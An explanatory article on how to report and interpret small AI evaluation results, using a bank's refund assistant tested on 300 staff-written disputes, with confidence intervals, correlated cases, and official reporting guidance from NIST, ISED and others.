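The table can also show that a developer is claiming too little. If a dangerous model would fail once in 100 prompts, a clean run on AdvBench's 520 prompts would justify cutting the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of ten. Kaur considers that a stronger claim than any developers now make in their published safety documents. If a dangerous model would fail once in 10,000 prompts, the same run supports only an upper bound of one in 174 on the failure rate, and the developer should report that bound instead of just saying it saw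 no harmful answers.

These sample sizes are too small if the cases are related. With the bank's 30 templates and a correlation of 0.1 between variants of the same template, an assistant that fails once in 100 disputes would pass all 300 cases 12% of the time. If the cases were independent, it would pass 4.9% of the time, so the bank's test would meet the 5% standard only in that case. The table also applies to customers only if the test cases resemble what they send.

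### What a short report should contain

Kaur also proposes a reporting template with 22 fields for each category of harm, and says that laboratories already hold all the data it requires. That seems optimistic, because one field is the rate at which the test would detect a model with a known fault, and someone has to measure that on such a model. Another is the rate at which the test would wrongly flag an acceptable model, which Kaur lists among the paper's limitations as even harder to estimate.

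A team with a few hundred hand-written cases can report just seven fields. A reader can calculate most of the others, such as the power of the test or the likelihood ratio, from the counts and a few assumptions. But a reader can't work out where the cases came from or which are variants of one another. For the refund test, the report could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| How the bank obtained the cases | Staff wrote them from the refund rules, before anyone had run the assistant on them |
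| Unit counted | One verdict per dispute, from a single run |
| Exact counts | 300 disputes, 9 wrong verdicts, 0 serious errors |
| Grouping | 30 templates with ten variants each; failures on five templates (3, 2, 2, 1 and 1) |
| 95% interval | About 93% to 99%, allowing for the grouping |
| Types covered | 18 routine and 12 unusual templates, whose types include 270 of 300 random records from last year |
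| Types known to be missing | Joint-account disagreements, payments after an account holder's death |

The first and last entries are not in the original template. The template has fields for the kind of test and how much the test differs from each part of real use, but none for who wrote the cases or which types of cases they left out.

Published results often omit even the most basic of these facts. In a preliminary review of nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one rate of harmful answers reported with both the number of failures and the number of trials. None of the documents described how the trials were related.

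### What official guidance asks for

In January 2026, NIST published AI 800-2, a draft guide to running automated benchmarks. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft tells evaluators to report confidence intervals or standard errors, qualify their claims and avoid applying results beyond the purpose of the test. The draft is mainly for technical staff, but NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, also asks for comments from people who use the results, including procurement specialists.

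In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten government members, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. It recommends stating what a test leaves out, and defining what the test measures before running it, because the definition limits the claims that the results can support. It also treats variety among the cases separately from their number. More cases give a comparison more power, while more varied cases reduce the risk that a shared quirk distorts the score. By that standard, the bank's 300 disputes are a fair number of cases with rather little variety.

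But the guide assumes evaluators are using existing tests. It explicitly leaves out how to build a test and how to interpret the results, the two things a team with a hand-built set most needs help with. It still refers readers to NIST's draft.

ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post on a Canadian government site, says more about interpretation. It proposes confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and illustrates them with a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, where the interval runs from 74% to 89%. Those limits match Wilson's interval. (The normal approximation would give 76% to 90%.)

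The post adds that if another model got 87 right, the overlap between the two intervals might mean there was no statistical reason to think it better. That is correct for these scores. Even in the strongest case for the second model, where it gets every question the first got right plus four more, the difference wouldn't be significant. But overlap is a poor general test. The intervals for 291 and 285 correct verdicts out of 300 also overlap, but the difference is significant if the second assistant fails the same nine disputes as the first and six more.

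ISED also recommends that evaluators disclose conflicts of interest, which matters here because the bank is testing a product it hopes to launch. It suggests that evaluators who have to keep a test set private describe how they created and checked it, perhaps with a few invented examples. The bank could do this without giving its cases to anyone who might train a model on them.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which kind of error the model makes. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the example of a hiring tool, where one firm may care most about missing strong candidates and another about letting weak ones through. For more detail, it refers readers to IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), voluntary guidelines from Singapore that draw on tests by more than 30 companies. The bank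 could likewise report wrongly refused refunds, which cost customers money, separately from wrongly promised ones, which cost the bank money.

### Rewriting "97% reliable"

The slide for the launch meeting might say, "The assistant is 97% reliable." The smallest correction is to replace the percentage with what happened:

> The assistant gave the right verdict in 291 of 300 test disputes.

This is true, but most readers will still take it as a forecast for customers. The next version names the population that the interval describes:

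> We expect it to be right on about 93% to 99% of further disputes that our staff might write in the same way.

A reader now knows how uncertain the score is, but could still assume that staff write the same kinds of dispute as customers send. The full version deals with that:

> Our staff wrote 300 disputes, in 30 groups of ten similar cases, and ran the assistant once on each. It gave the right verdict in 291. On further disputes written in the same way, we expect it to be right about 93% to 99% of the time. We haven't tested it on customers' own messages, and about one in ten of last year's disputes was of a type we didn't test, such as a payment made after the account holder's death. The assistant got at least seven of the ten cases right in every group, so it doesn't consistently fail on any of the 30 situations we tested.

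The last sentence is the strongest conclusion left, and it is more useful to the people improving the assistant than the original slide. It is still modest, because an assistant that got half of all variants of one template wrong would get at least seven of ten right 17% of the time. The mention of a single run also matters. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which draws on Rabanser and colleagues' work on agents, says that developers shouldn't present single-run results as establishing reliable capability.

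If the slide has room for only one line, that line could be "291 of 300 staff-written disputes right, not yet tested on customers' messages". This leaves out the interval but keeps the fact most likely to change the decision.

### Rewriting "no serious errors"

The bank's clean safety result needs to be restated in the same way. "The assistant is safe" becomes "The assistant made no serious errors in 300 test disputes", and then "With 95% confidence, it makes serious errors in at most 1.4% of disputes like these". The 1.4% figure allows for the grouping.

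That result includes many cases in which a serious error was impossible. If a serious error means refusing a refund to a customer whose account a thief has emptied, the assistant can't make one in a dispute about a late parcel. Suppose only 40 of the 300 cases involve such a theft, in four groups of ten. The upper bound for those cases is 7.2% if they are independent and about 10% if the variants have a correlation of 0.1. The bank should report the bound for theft cases, because a customer who has been robbed wants to know the risk in those cases, not in disputes generally.

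> The assistant made no serious errors in our test, but only 40 of the 300 disputes, in four groups of ten, could have led to one. In theft cases like these, it could still wrongly refuse a refund up to about 10% of the time (95% upper bound). Our staff wrote all 40, and each account record showed the theft. We haven't tested thefts that customers describe in their own words, or thefts missing from the record. We therefore can't say that wrongful refusals are rare among customers.

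The bank could also make the result sound much better by reporting the error as a share of all disputes. If thefts of this kind make up 1% of real disputes, and the written cases are as hard as the real ones, a bound of 10% within thefts means the error affects at most about one dispute in 1,000 overall. This calculation is legitimate, and it gives a tighter limit than 1.4% because it uses outside knowledge about when the error can occur. But the bank should print both "at most one customer in 1,000" and "up to one robbed customer in ten", because they describe the same result.

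### Testing to find faults and testing to certify

Developers have good reason to work with small sets. Husain and Shankar (2026), in *How many examples do I need for an eval?*, tell teams to start with 100 varied records of real sessions, read at least 30 without an AI's suggestions, and write down whatever looks wrong. Teams should read at least 100 in total and continue until they stop finding new kinds of failure. They then keep a set of important tasks and confirmed failures to rerun after each change. These sets often grow to 100 or more examples, but their size depends on how many it takes to cover every important task and known failure.

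Reading 100 random records is a sensible way to find faults to fix. A fault that affects 3% of sessions has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in the sample. The team would fix it whether the true rate was 2% or 4%, so labelling more cases would mostly delay the repair.

The same data are much less suitable for estimating a rate. Some failures need judgement to spot, such as an explanation that would mislead a customer, and a team may use another language model to judge them. Husain and Shankar recommend labelling 100 to 200 examples of each kind of failure to develop and check the judge, with 30 to 50 good answers and as many bad ones in the final test where possible. Suppose a judge catches 45 of 50 bad answers and wrongly flags two of 50 good ones. It will help the team find faults, but if the true failure rate in real use is 1%, it will flag about 4.9% of answers, and about four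 out of five of those flags will be false alarms. The team can't correct for this accurately, because two false alarms in 50 are consistent with a false-alarm rate anywhere from 1% to 13%.

A regulator or buyer, by contrast, usually can't repair the system, so a list of its faults doesn't tell them whether to accept it. They need to know how often customers will encounter those faults and how bad the consequences will be. Princeton University points to aviation, where, before entering service, a system must meet a reliability target that depends on the consequences of failure. Buyers are beginning to get help. NIST has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, to support the evaluation of AI during procurement.

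Medicine went through a similar change. Kaur recounts that regulators once treated the absence of side effects in small trials as evidence of safety, and that disasters such as thalidomide led to rules about planning trials and making them large enough. Doctors concluded that a trial's size limits what it can prove, not that small trials were useless. The paper recommends that AI developers likewise fix the categories of harm, the failure rates they want to detect and their decision criteria before they see the results. It also recommends that independent bodies keep test cases hidden from developers.

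Both sides are right about their own purpose, but a result meant for one purpose can mislead when used for the other. A seller who shows a buyer a 100% pass rate on past failures has shown that the repairs work. To learn the failure rate, the buyer still needs a fresh sample that the seller hasn't used for repairs.

### Whether the qualified claim can still guide a decision

The rewritten refund claim doesn't give the assistant's accuracy with real customers. Whether a manager can still use the claim depends on how accurate the assistant has to be.

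Suppose the bank first wants the assistant to draft verdicts for its staff. Staff need ten minutes to decide a dispute from scratch and four to check a draft. If the draft is wrong, they spend another ten minutes deciding the dispute themselves. With a failure rate of f, the average time is 4 + 10f minutes, so the assistant saves time if it is wrong in fewer than 60% of disputes.

The 300 cases are enough to justify starting the trial, even on very pessimistic assumptions. The largest drop in accuracy found by studies comparing tidier tests with more realistic ones would lower the bank's 97% to 71%. If the assistant also failed on every dispute of a type missing from the test, and those made up a tenth of real use, its accuracy would be 64%. The average dispute would then take 7.6 minutes, which is still less than ten. This holds only if staff really check the drafts, because approving them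 unread would in effect let the assistant decide alone.

Deliberately letting the assistant decide alone requires higher accuracy than using it to help staff. Princeton University likewise notes that an agent with 90% accuracy may be suitable for helping people but inadequate for replacing them. Suppose the bank will let the assistant answer customers directly only if it can show, with 95% confidence, that fewer than 5% of verdicts are wrong. The 300 written cases can't show this, because their confidence interval for accuracy extends down to 93%, which allows an error rate of 7%. The interval also doesn't describe the assistant's accuracy with real customers.

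A random sample of 300 real disputes might settle the question, but only if the assistant got no more than eight wrong, one fewer than in the staff's test. An assistant with a true failure rate of 3% would do that just 45% of the time. With 1,000 real disputes, the limit would be 38 wrong verdicts, and the same assistant would meet it about 94% of the time. The trial with staff would produce those disputes as a by-product, along with verdicts that people have checked. Serious errors would be harder to settle, because even if none occurred in 1,000 disputes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3,000 per million.
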